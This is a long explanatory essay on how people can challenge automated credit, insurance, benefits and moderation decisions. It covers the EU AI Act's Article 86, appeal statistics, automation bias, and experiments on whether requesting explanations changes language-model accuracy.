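The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, on the European Commission's information site, gives the article's current text. The high-risk uses it refers to, listed in Annex III of the Act, include credit scoring, hiring, education, public benefits and the administration of justice. The article's main advantage over the GDPR is that it covers decisions people make with an AI system's help. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. BEUC takes this to mean that Article 86 does not apply when the GDPR's right to an explanation does. On that reading, a rejected applicant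 would use the GDPR if the bank's software refused her, and Article 86 if an officer refused her on the basis of a score.

It is harder to say whether she can use it now. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed many duties for high-risk systems but did not change Article 86. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, shows that the Act applies generally from 2 August 2026. For the uses in Annex III, only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III are delayed until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* also gives.

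Two other provisions may leave Article 86 with no systems to apply to. The first is Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk. It is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which is already public.

The second, Article 111(2), is a bigger obstacle. The Omnibus rewrote it to cover high-risk systems already in use before Chapter III's application date. The Act applies to the operators of those systems, including deployers, only if the systems' design changes significantly from that date onwards. Every system in use in October 2026 predates December 2027, so on a literal reading no bank yet owes anyone an explanation under Article 86. A bank that never redesigned its system might not owe one afterwards either. Systems intended for public authorities must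 comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

A court might reject the literal reading for three reasons. Article 111(2) seems meant to spare organisations from rebuilding old systems, and explaining a decision requires no rebuilding. The wording also refers to a single application date for Chapter III, although the chapter has several. Finally, if legislators had wanted to postpone Article 86, they could have added it to the list. Still, the literal reading is strong enough that an applicant should not rely on Article 86 alone before December 2027.

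She might also not know that an AI system was involved. Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make decisions about them. That duty is in the postponed part, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists it as having a grace period. So even on the reading that favours applicants, someone can currently have a right to an explanation of a system's role without anyone being required to tell her that the system was used.

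The right is also narrow. Metikoš and van Domselaar observe that the only other procedural right the Act adds is a right to complain to the authorities under Article 85. An applicant who learns from the explanation that the bank used the wrong record must turn to the GDPR or national law for a correction. BEUC, a consumer lobby that can be expected to ask for more, wants deployers to provide explanations without waiting for a request, and to give reasons within a short deadline if they refuse a request. The first proposal would be a real improvement, because people who don't suspect a problem won't ask for an explanation.

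### American adverse-action notices

American credit law has worked roughly this way since the 1970s. A lender that turns down an applicant must normally notify her within 30 days. The notice must give the specific main reasons or tell her that she can get them by asking within 60 days. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires this whether a person or a program made the decision, so nobody needs to prove how automated it was. Under the regulation that implements the Act, it is not enough for the lender to say that she failed to reach the required score.

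The Fair Credit Reporting Act goes further for records. If a lender, insurer or employer acts against someone because of a consumer report, it must say which agency supplied the report. That person can then get a free copy and dispute any entry. The agency usually has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete an entry that is inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify. So a plausible dispute puts the burden of proof on the agency. If Aisha lived in the United States and her false debt figure came from such a report, she would not have to prove that the debt was somebody else's.

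These laws help most with false records and do not offer the same protection against errors in the model. A lender can state truthfully that "too many recent defaults" lowered the score without showing that the model gives defaults the right weight. The lender also does not have to say in the notice what threshold it applied or why.

### What each allocation costs

The argument for making the person affected prove that an output is wrong is that most outputs are right, and nobody then has to spend money defending them. This is roughly why Parliament abolished section 69. The rule harms people who have a good case but no evidence, and that harm does not appear in any budget.

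A simple comparison shows when each arrangement is better. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 50 of them wrongly, and each uncorrected mistake costs the applicant 2,000 euros. The bank can check a refusal for 100 euros and will find nine in ten of the mistakes it checks. An applicant who has to prove a mistake herself spends 200 euros and succeeds four times in ten, because the bank holds most of the evidence. Consider three rules:

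- **The applicant must prove the mistake.** If all 50 try, they spend 10,000 euros, and 30 mistakes remain, which cost 60,000. The total is 70,000 euros.
- **The bank must check every refusal.** It spends 100,000 euros, and 5 mistakes remain, which cost 10,000. The total is 110,000 euros.
- **The bank must check a refusal once the applicant gives a specific reason for doubt.** Suppose 40 of the wrongly refused applicants and 60 of the others do so, at 20 euros each. They spend 2,000 euros, the bank spends 10,000, and 14 mistakes remain, which cost 28,000. The total is 40,000 euros.

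The third rule does best here, but the result depends on the stakes. If an uncorrected mistake costs 20,000 euros, the totals under the three rules become 610,000, 200,000 and 292,000 euros, and the bank should check every case. Likewise, a phone company can reasonably wait for a customer to complain, but a prosecutor, or a government that takes back money people have already spent, should have evidence before acting.

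The third rule, which requires a challenge first, also works only if the organisation discloses enough for people to make one. If the bank did not disclose its records, perhaps only 10 of the wrongly refused applicants and 15 of the others would have a specific reason to give. The bank would find 9 mistakes and miss 41, and the total would rise from 40,000 to 85,000 euros.

Putting the burden on the deployer has drawbacks that the comparison leaves out. If a bank had to lend whenever it could not prove a refusal right, it would lend to people who could not repay, and some of them would end up worse off. A benefits agency under the same rule would fail to recover some real overpayments. Organisations may also comply by sending standard paragraphs that tell people nothing useful, or stop using a system that made fewer mistakes than their staff. It therefore seems right to require a bank to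 investigate and answer a challenge to a credit refusal, but not to make it lend whenever some doubt remains.

The two sides also know different things, so neither should have to prove everything. The bank can easily produce its records, its error logs, the version of the model it used and its test results. Only the applicant knows that an illness caused her defaults, so it is reasonable to ask her for a doctor's letter. A rule that divided the burden of proof this way would have given Misra the error logs she asked for. It would also have made Australia's benefits agency find out for itself what people had earned, since it had the power to ask their employers.

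## What happens when people can appeal

In the bank example, the cheapest rule required the bank to check a refusal only when the applicant raised a specific doubt about it. This works only if wrongly refused people come forward and the bank's check finds the mistake, and often one of these doesn't happen.

### Five points at which a challenge can fail

The independent researcher Matthew Stewart, in *Beyond Explanation*, treats a challenge as a series of stages, each depending on the one before. It can break down at five points, which look like this for a refused loan applicant:

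| Failure | What happens to her | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The bank refuses her without saying why | Stated reasons |
| Explanation without evidence | The bank says her debts are too high, but she cannot check the figure | Access to the record, to similar cases or to tests of the model |
| Evidence without a forum | She can prove the figure is wrong, but nobody will hear her | A body that takes appeals |
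| A forum without standards | A reviewer hears her and can decide however he likes | Published criteria |
| Standards without remedies | The reviewer agrees with her, and the refusal stands | A duty to correct the decision |

Stewart thinks lawmakers and researchers have concentrated on the first failure and neglected the other four. Seema Misra suffered the second failure when she could not get Horizon's error logs. Stewart is a little harsh when he says that American credit-reporting law gives people no means of verification, because it lets them dispute entries in their credit reports. But they can't find out whether a correction would change the lender's decision.

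The fourth failure is easy to miss because the applicant does get a hearing. To illustrate a usable standard, Stewart imagines Maria, who is 58 and scores 0.42 on a hiring program with a pass mark of 0.60. When she changes only her graduation year, from 1991 to 2011, her score rises to 0.71. Under his proposal, if a change moves someone across the pass mark, the employer must justify the difference. The employer might have a good answer, but a reviewer could no longer dismiss Maria by saying her score seemed reasonable.

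### What 168 legal cases can show

Stewart also collected 168 court and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions, dating from 2012 to 2025. He counted a case as won if it ended in a judgment for the challenger, a court order, an official finding against the organisation, or a settlement of at least $50,000.

| Challenger's access to evidence | Won | Lost | Unresolved | Share of resolved cases won |
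|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 | 9% |

Challengers with some evidence won 101 of 109 resolved cases, and those with none won 1 of 11. The one win without evidence involved California's unemployment agency, which had locked large numbers of people out of their benefits and relented after a public outcry.

As Stewart himself says, these figures don't mean that giving someone evidence raises her chance of winning from 9 to 93 per cent. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, so many hopeless cases never reach a court. People who obtain the evidence and find nothing wrong tend to drop the matter, so their cases don't appear in the table as losses. Judges may also order disclosure more readily when a claim already looks strong, so the strength of a case could produce both the access to evidence and the win.

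The way Stewart gathered and coded the cases makes the contrast look even larger. He collected consent decrees, settlements above $50,000 and formal findings from regulators, and these are mostly wins by his own definition. In borderline cases, he recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims were general. But people with specific claims are more likely to win, however they arrived at those claims.

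He was also the only coder. Two weeks after the first round, he coded 50 of the cases again and reached the same verdict on access in 47. This shows he was consistent, but someone who knows how a case ended can make the same biased judgement twice. One of his tables has eight losses despite evidence, and another has seven. A more serious limit is that only 11 resolved cases lacked evidence. One win in 11 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 40 per cent.

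Cases with evidence would have the higher success rate however the unresolved cases were decided. If every unresolved case without evidence succeeded and every unresolved case with evidence failed, the success rates would be 64 per cent (18 of 28) without evidence and 72 per cent (101 of 140) with it, which is a small difference.

Stewart uses six lawsuits against online platforms to argue that evidence is not always enough to win. He codes all six as having full access to the evidence and attributes their failure to Section 230, the American law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. These are weak examples. Courts dismissed the suits early, before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, so it is doubtful that anyone had full access. In one of them, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, the Supreme Court relied on the limits of an anti-terrorism statute, not on Section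 230.

His comparison of explanations with evidence is more interesting. The four challengers who had received detailed explanations but no evidence all lost. Among those with evidence, the success rate was between 92 and 94 per cent whether the explanation was detailed, vague or missing. This fits the experience of the sub-postmasters, but four cases are too few to establish a rule.

### How often people appeal, and how often they win

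Most disputes never become legal cases, so large organisations' records of appeals give a better idea of what usually happens than court cases do. Some of the best records come from Medicare Advantage, the government-funded private insurance plans that cover about 33 million older and disabled Americans. These plans require doctors to get the insurer's approval before providing certain treatments.

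In 2024 the insurers decided 52.8 million such requests and denied 4.1 million of them in whole or in part, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, an American health-policy research organisation. Patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5 per cent of the denials. The insurers partly or fully overturned 80.7 per cent of the denials that were appealed.

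KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives the newest reversal rate, 67 per cent for 2025. This figure covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers and weights each insurer by its number of members, so it does not show that the rate fell from the earlier 81 per cent. The figures also don't show whether appealing became more common, because the insurers did not have to publish how many appeals they received.

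A reversal does not always mean that the insurer judged badly. KFF points out that the doctor may have left out a document the first time and sent it with the appeal. In that case, the denial was correct given the documents the insurer had at the time.

The European Union's Digital Services Act lets people complain to an online platform that has removed their post, suspended their account or made their content harder to find. In the Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions and platforms reversed nearly 50 million of them, or 30 per cent, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

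Users can also take a dispute to a certified body outside the platform. One such body, the Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 complaints between April 2025 and March 2026, according to Courthouse News. MLex's *Most content-moderation decisions were overturned by EU appeals body, report finds* (2025) reports that the centre overturned more than three-quarters of the decisions it reviewed from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube between November 2024 and August 2025.

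The reversal rates of 30 per cent inside the platforms and over 75 per cent outside them are not directly comparable, because the two groups of complaints differ. People who go to an outside body may have stronger cases. The centre also complained that platforms cooperated inconsistently. If it rules for the user whenever a platform sends nothing, some of its reversals don't show that the platform made a mistake.

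A test by HateAid, a German organisation that helps victims of online abuse, avoids part of this problem because HateAid chose the cases. It reported content it considered illegal and complained when platforms refused to act. *Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a parliamentary question to the Commission (Arimont, 2026), gives the success rate of these internal complaints as 24 per cent in 2024 and 7.2 per cent in 2025. If HateAid was right about the law, the low rates mean that platforms failed to correct their mistakes, although the rates alone might suggest that platforms seldom made any.

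None of these totals separates automated decisions from human ones. American insurers do not have to report which denials began with a program. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to tell each user whether they used automated means, so a breakdown should be possible, but the Commission's headline figures combine the two.

Human and automated decisions can be hard to tell apart. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed more than 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, after a program had picked out the claims. Cigna disputed this and said the program helped it pay for routine tests faster. If ProPublica's figures are right, a table that listed those denials as human decisions would be accurate only in the sense that doctors signed them.

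### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal, and reviewers overturn 80 of the refusals. The 80 per cent overturn rate applies only to the refusals that were appealed. Even if every ruling on appeal is right, the bank's error rate across all 1,000 refusals could be anywhere from 8 per cent (80 in 1,000), if the other 900 were all right, to 98 per cent (980 in 1,000), if they were all wrong.

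In general, if *a* is the share of refusals that people appeal and *v* is the share of appeals that succeed,

*a* × *v* ≤ share of wrong refusals ≤ 1 − *a* × (1 − *v*).

In Medicare Advantage in 2024, 11.5 per cent of denials were appealed (*a* = 0.115), and 80.7 per cent of those appeals succeeded at least in part (*v* = 0.807). Counting a partial reversal as an error, between 9 and 98 per cent of all denials were wrong, depending on whether the unappealed denials were all right or all wrong. The true share could fall outside this range if reviewers sometimes rule wrongly.

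People confuse the share of appeals that succeed with the share of all decisions that are wrong. In 2023, patients sued UnitedHealth over nH Predict, a program that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. They alleged that it had a 90 per cent error rate, because patients who appealed won about nine times in ten. The same complaint said that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appealed. If both figures are accurate, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.18 to 99.98 per cent. UnitedHealth denies that the program makes its coverage decisions.

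An organisation can raise its overturn rate by making appeals harder. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. With a simple form, 80 of the wrongly refused applicants and 320 of the others appeal. Accurate reviewers overturn 80 of these 400 refusals, or 20 per cent. If the bank then introduces a ten-page form, and only 40 of the wrongly refused applicants and 10 of the others appeal, reviewers overturn 40 of 50, or 80 per cent. The original decisions are as good as before, but the bank corrects half as many mistakes.

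Estimating the error rate requires reviewing some cases that nobody appealed. Suppose the bank with 80 successful appeals out of 100 rechecks a random 100 of its other 900 refusals and finds 5 mistakes. That suggests about 45 mistakes among the 900. Adding the 80 found on appeal gives 125 mistakes in 1,000 refusals, an error rate of 12.5 per cent. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true rate is probably between 9.5 and 18 per cent. Without the recheck, the bank would know only that it was between 8 and 98 per cent.

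### Who appeals and who gains

Some people with good cases are more likely to appeal than others. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) examines property tax in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The county assessor mails owners an estimate of their home's value, and their tax depends on it. Since 2021, starting in Chicago, the assessor has been introducing a machine-learning model that combines many small decision trees. Owners can appeal to the assessor and then to a separate Board of Review.

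Liu's records cover 2021 to 2024 and contain 3.7 million yearly assessments. Owners appealed 13 per cent of them to the assessor, and half of those who appealed ended up with a lower value. When one home was assessed at 2.7 times as much as another of the same class in the same township, its owner was 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal. Among homes whose owners appealed, the higher-assessed one was 23 points more likely to get a reduction, and its average reduction was 3 points larger.

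Appeals also varied with the racial makeup of the neighbourhood. Liu compared homes with the same assessed value in neighbourhoods with different shares of Black and Hispanic residents. Owners in a neighbourhood with only Black and Hispanic residents were 5 percentage points less likely to appeal than owners in a neighbourhood with none, and those who did appeal were 12 points less likely to have professional representation. Yet they were 8 points more likely to win. Perhaps they appealed only when the value was obviously too high. Liu can't confirm this, because the records don't show how accurate the values were for owners who didn't appeal.

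The county had long valued cheap homes at a higher fraction of their price than expensive ones, and the new model reduced this bias in Chicago but did not remove it. Owners of cheap homes therefore had the most reason to appeal, yet they were the least likely to do so. Their bills can also rise slightly when other owners win appeals, because local governments in Illinois largely decide how much tax to raise in total before dividing it among owners.

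But these unequal appeals had little effect on the overall pattern. Liu measures the bias by how steeply the ratio of assessed value to sale price falls as the price rises. In Chicago in 2020 the slope was −0.430, where 0 would be fair, and the new model moved it by 0.216, about halfway to zero. With the values that remained after both stages of appeal, the slope starts at −0.433 and again moves by 0.216. Appeals changed the values of only 15 per cent of the homes sold, and the average cut across all of them was 1.2 per cent.

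The better model helped owners who would never have appealed, which no improvement to the appeal form could have done. This result is tentative because it comes from comparing only three parts of the county, and the same model brought no detectable gain in the southern suburbs in 2023. But it suggests that an institution worried about who appeals should look first at how it makes the original decisions.

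### Whether an appeal option makes a decision seem fairer

Appeals might matter to people even when they change few outcomes. In *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Yurrita (2023) objects that most experiments on perceived fairness test explanations in isolation, as ends in themselves. She wants researchers to judge explanations by how well they serve the right to contest. She also wants explanations to cover why an organisation built the system, as well as what the system decided.

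In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) tested explanations, human oversight and the chance to contest a decision in a single experiment. They showed 267 people a loan scenario and varied which of the three it included. Explanations improved informational fairness, meaning people's sense that they had been given adequate information. The chance to contest improved procedural fairness, meaning how fair they found the process. Both kinds of fairness contributed to how fair people found the decision overall. The experiment found no evidence that human oversight made a difference, but it doesn't rule one out.

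People may care more about having a human handle the appeal than the original decision. In *What's the Appeal?*, Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues (2022) asked participants to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a quick result and a chance to take part, and they rated human review with participation as the fairest. Some of their reasons were about being understood and treated with dignity, but they also thought such a review was more likely to end in their favour.

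That last reason calls for caution about this kind of research. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (Rasel, Amlan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that compared five styles of explanation, including one based on audit findings. Explanations generally improved understanding, but people's views of fairness depended more on whether they got what they wanted than on the style of explanation. A participant who rates an imaginary loan procedure has also lost nothing, so her answers may not predict how a real applicant would feel about being refused.

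An older experiment separates the effect of being heard from the effect of having influence. In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990), an experimenter set students a work target. Some could give their opinion before he decided, others only after he had announced the target, and a third group had no say. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards, when their opinion could no longer change the target, still thought it fairer than those who never spoke.

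### Whether acceptance is a gain when decisions are no better

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, gives a reason to value acceptance in its own right. He uses "legitimacy" as sociologists do, to mean a widespread belief among the governed that someone exercises power over them rightfully. When a system lacks legitimacy, people resist it or demand rules that hamper it, even if its decisions are good. He thinks institutions can earn legitimacy through rules the public recognises, reasons it can follow and a credible way to have decisions reviewed, but he insists that these measures don't replace making the system safe.

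This argument is persuasive when the decision is right. If the bank has correctly refused someone, a fair hearing may spare her months of pointless dispute. It also treats her with respect, which is worth something even if she leaves just as angry.

Making people more willing to accept decisions can do harm when the decisions are wrong. Suppose the bank wrongly refuses 50 applicants, 30 of whom would normally complain to a regulator. The bank then adds an appeal stage in which the reviewer confirms every refusal. If 20 of those 30 now feel that somebody has considered their case and don't complain, the regulator hears from 10 people instead of 30. Everyone in a survey might say the process had become fairer, even though the bank had corrected nothing and was less likely to be found out.

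An appeal procedure, like an explanation, is merely persuasive if it makes people more likely to accept right and wrong decisions alike. Measures of perceived fairness cannot detect this. To test for it, researchers would have to use decisions they knew to be right or wrong and see which ones people stopped disputing after a review.

Abiri sees a related danger in the court-like bodies that companies set up for themselves, such as Meta's Oversight Board. These bodies can constrain how a company applies its rules, but they don't show why the company should be the one making those rules.

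### Whether reviewers defer to the machine

A second look adds little if the reviewer adopts the system's answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. Some of its suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 20 per cent of the time and very experienced ones 45 per cent.

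However, people do not always defer. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the county's program display some wrong risk scores. The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, though nobody had told them about the fault. Unlike a radiologist, who has only the image and her own reading of it, they had also spoken to callers or read the family's records, and could compare what they learned with the score.

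Explanations are an unreliable substitute for such evidence. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024) had people check a program that guessed occupations from short biographies. People overrode the program more when the explanation highlighted words associated with gender, and less when it highlighted words that seemed relevant to the job. Neither kind of explanation helped them tell right guesses from wrong ones.

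Most of this research concerns people who make the original decision with a machine's help. A reviewer who hears an appeal is in a better position, because the person affected has told him what she thinks is wrong and may have sent new documents. The reversal rates at insurers and platforms show that reviewers often change decisions. But a reviewer may be reluctant to contradict both a colleague and a program.

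### Green's case against human-oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies. According to Green, the evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, such as spotting a bad recommendation. He argues that because everyone assumes they can, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch it.

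The *Loomis* judgment illustrates the second step. The Wisconsin court allowed judges to see a secret risk score partly because they would weigh it against other information, but nobody tested whether judges could do this well. The court relied on the presence of a human decision-maker instead of evidence about the score.

The Allegheny County study is a problem for the first step if Green claims that human oversight never works. The weaker claim that nobody should assume it works is enough for his conclusion. He would have agencies show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, give evidence that any planned human oversight is effective, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting the algorithm.

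Green's argument also isn't a reason to abolish appeals. If a benefits agency already uses a bad model, removing the reviewer leaves claimants worse off whenever he would have caught some of its errors. But by that argument, the agency can't justify using the model by citing the reviewer unless it has checked how many errors he catches. It could measure this by adding cases with known mistakes to his queue.

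### What a real second look requires

Abiri asks for impartial review with published timelines, access for reviewers, and remedies that fix both the outcome and the rule behind it. Similarly, under the EU data-protection authorities' 2018 guidelines on automated decisions, the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the decision, and must assess all the relevant data, including anything new from the person affected.

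A reviewer's independence depends first on who employs them. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an outside body. Insurers in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and on the subsidised insurance marketplaces face no automatic outside review. In 2025, Medicaid insurers reversed 47 per cent of appealed denials and marketplace insurers reversed 43 per cent, compared with 67 per cent in Medicare Advantage. According to KFF, the health department's inspector general has suggested that insurers review appeals more carefully when they know an outsider may review them next. This is plausible, though the three markets differ in many other ways.

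A reviewer should also judge the case independently of the score. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice under designs that forced them to think, such as having them decide before seeing the advice. Participants liked these designs least, so a bank that let staff pick the review procedure they preferred would probably end up with a worse one.

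Reviewers need enough time to read each file. If a loan file takes 20 minutes to read, a reviewer can get through 24 in an eight-hour day. If the bank gives him 200 a day, he has 2.4 minutes for each and will have to rely on the score, whatever his instructions say. Regulators could ask for these figures more easily than they could judge whether a review was "meaningful".

The reviewer needs the original record, the version of the model that produced the decision, and whatever the applicant has sent. Without the record, the reviewer can only check whether the score is above the threshold, which the bank's software has already done. It is just as important that the reviewer can reverse the decision without penalty. If a manager questions every reversal but never a confirmation, the reviewer will soon learn that confirming is safer.

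Finally, the institution has to learn from the appeals it loses. If Aisha's debt figure was wrong because a supplier had sent the bank old data, hundreds of others may have the same error, and the bank should look for them without waiting for each to complain. Institutions should be careful about using successful appeals as training data. If Cook County trained a model on values corrected on appeal, the data would include more reductions for expensive homes, because their owners appeal and win more often. The model might then value such homes too low initially. Reviewing a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed would help correct for this, and would also let the county estimate how many mistakes its appeals had missed.

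## Whether asking for reasons makes outputs better

Requiring a bank's reviewers to write down their reasons may improve their decisions, as well as help people judge those decisions afterwards. A reviewer who knows he will have to explain a refusal might read the record more carefully and notice that Aisha's debt figure is out of date. Psychologists have tested this idea on people for decades, and researchers are now testing it on language models.

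### What accountability does to people

Psychologists use "accountability" for the expectation that one will have to justify one's judgements to somebody. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the experiments on it and found no general benefit. Accountability led people to think more carefully and self-critically mainly under certain conditions, and three of them are relevant here:

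- People learned that they would be accountable before they had formed an opinion.
- They did not know what their audience thought.
- The audience cared about how they reached the judgement, not just about the result.

People who know their manager's opinion can save themselves trouble by agreeing with it, and people who have already committed to a position tend to look for arguments that support it. Asking them for reasons can therefore improve the reasons they give without improving their judgement.

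Accountability's other effects are also mixed. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments in which accountable people paid more attention to evidence against their views and gave probabilities that better matched how often they were right. In other experiments, accountability made people defend their past wasteful spending, give weight to barely relevant information, or accept bad arguments that sounded plausible. It can also make people more cautious without making them more accurate. For example, a loan officer whose superiors blame him only for defaults will refuse more applicants, good and bad, without getting any better at telling them apart.

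Most of this evidence comes from laboratories. *Do the Right Thing* describes a simulated meeting about advertising copy with professional staff from several agencies. Accountability could lead them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

A much larger experiment contradicts what the review found about results. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability or to none. Participants could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Some were held accountable for following guidelines on good forecasting, some for their accuracy, and some for both. Accountable forecasters did better than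 those with no accountability, and those accountable for accuracy did better than those accountable for their methods. The gap grew over time. However, forecasters accountable for their methods shared knowledge that was more useful to other people.

Chang and colleagues point out that earlier experiments mostly lasted a single session and used tasks with a known best procedure. Nobody knows the best procedure for predicting world events, and the forecasters had months to learn from their results. The fairness of the comparison also depends on the quality of the guidelines, since worse guidelines would make accountability for method look worse.

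A bank cannot simply copy the tournament, because it sees only the results of the loans it makes, and a reviewer judged on those results would learn to refuse more people. The bank would do better to tell the reviewer, before he sees the score, that someone will ask how he reached his decision, and not to tell him what the manager hopes he will decide.

### Three demands on a language model

These findings do not transfer directly to language models, which have no job to lose and no past decision to be embarrassed about. But timing matters for models too, since only text that comes before an answer can affect it. A user can make three different demands:

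- **Reason before answering.** The model writes out its working and then the answer, so the working can change the answer.
- **Explain alongside the answer.** The model gives an answer and an explanation in the same reply. If the explanation comes second, it cannot affect the answer, but the request for it still can, since the request precedes both.
- **Defend an answer already given.** The request arrives after the answer, so the model can only stand by that answer or give another one in a new reply.

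When the working comes first, the chance of a right answer is an average over the different workings the model might write:

P(right) = sum over all workings of P(working) × P(right, given that working).

Suppose that, when the chemistry reader asks for the working, the model starts from the acidity of ammonium 90 per cent of the time and then reaches the correct answer, 5.1, in 98 per cent of cases. The other 10 per cent of the time, it starts from the idea that salts are neutral and reaches 5.1 in only 5 per cent of cases. Its overall chance of being right is 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.887. If a bare answer would have been right 80 per cent of the time, asking for the working adds almost nine percentage points.

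Now suppose a misleading sentence in the question makes the model start from the wrong idea 30 per cent of the time. Its chance of being right falls to 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.701. Writing out the steps helps a model carry out a method correctly, but doesn't ensure that it picks the right method.

Many current models produce hidden reasoning before their visible reply, whether or not the user asks for it. Asking such a model to explain itself may only add visible text to an answer it has already worked out.

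### Sixty economics problems

The largest of three recent experiments on requested explanations is by Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*. He gave 38 language models 60 graduate problems in microeconomics, each with one verifiable answer. Every problem had a clean version and a version with an irrelevant passage, and he posed each version with and without the sentence "Provide a complete explanation." Each model answered all four combinations five times, which gave 45,402 usable responses:

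| Version of the problem | Right without the request | Right with the request | Gain in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Clean | 55.2% | 62.2% | 7.0 |
| With an irrelevant passage | 43.6% | 49.1% | 5.5 |
| Loss from the passage | 11.6 points | 13.1 points | |

Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by 6.2 points on average (standard error 1.6), so the true gain for problems and models like these is probably between 3 and 9 points. The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 points on average, and asking for an explanation did not detectably reduce this loss. Akimitsu estimates that the loss was 1.4 points larger when he asked for an explanation (standard error 1.3). This is compatible with no difference, but the request is unlikely to remove more than about one of the twelve points.

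This gain of 6.2 points is the effect of asking for an explanation, which is smaller than the difference between explaining and not explaining. The models explained themselves in 58 per cent of responses when nobody asked them to, and in 93 per cent when Akimitsu did. If the request worked only by adding explanations that the models would not otherwise have written, each extra explanation would be worth about 6.2 ÷ 0.345 = 18 points. That is probably too high, because the request may also have improved explanations that the models would have written anyway.

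On clean problems, asking for reasons roughly doubled the length of replies from the five models with no separate reasoning mode. It added only about 10 per cent to replies from models that reason by default, and did not detectably lengthen their hidden reasoning. If the request helps by making a model write out its steps, models with no reasoning mode should gain more from it. The request also adds more to the cost of using those models, since users usually pay by the token.

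The explanations rarely showed that the irrelevant passage had misled a model. When models were asked to explain their answers, adding the passage lowered the share of responses whose reasoning matched the reference solution from 58 to 46 per cent. But the share whose answer followed from the reasoning shown barely changed, falling from 86 to 85 per cent. A reader who checked only whether the answer followed from the reasoning would therefore have missed most of the new mistakes.

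Akimitsu, the only author, used another language model to grade most of the responses. A second model gave the same verdicts 97.6 per cent of the time on a sample of 2,634, though two models can make the same mistake. The harm from irrelevant passages was even larger among the 7,434 responses that he graded with a fixed rule, so lenient grading by a model probably didn't cause it. A more important limit is the lack of variety, since all 45,402 runs used the same 60 problems from one branch of economics.

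### Art history and a word game

Asking for reasons can also lower accuracy. *EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026) tested 12 models on 871 art-history questions from Italian school exercises and American examinations. In one condition, the models gave only an answer, and in the other they also had to fill in a field with two to four sentences of justification. Adding the justification raised accuracy for all three Claude models, by at most 2.6 points, but lowered it for the Gemini and GPT models. The largest losses were 12.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and 6.7 for GPT-5.4 Nano.

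The small gains are weak evidence. Spinaci and colleagues ran each model only once per question and condition. Their overall score weights seven question formats equally, so the 49 questions about finding errors in a text count as much as the 370 ordinary multiple-choice questions. A gain of 2.6 points could come from about nine questions in the smallest format. On the ordinary multiple-choice questions, the justification lowered accuracy by an average of 0.9 points across the models.

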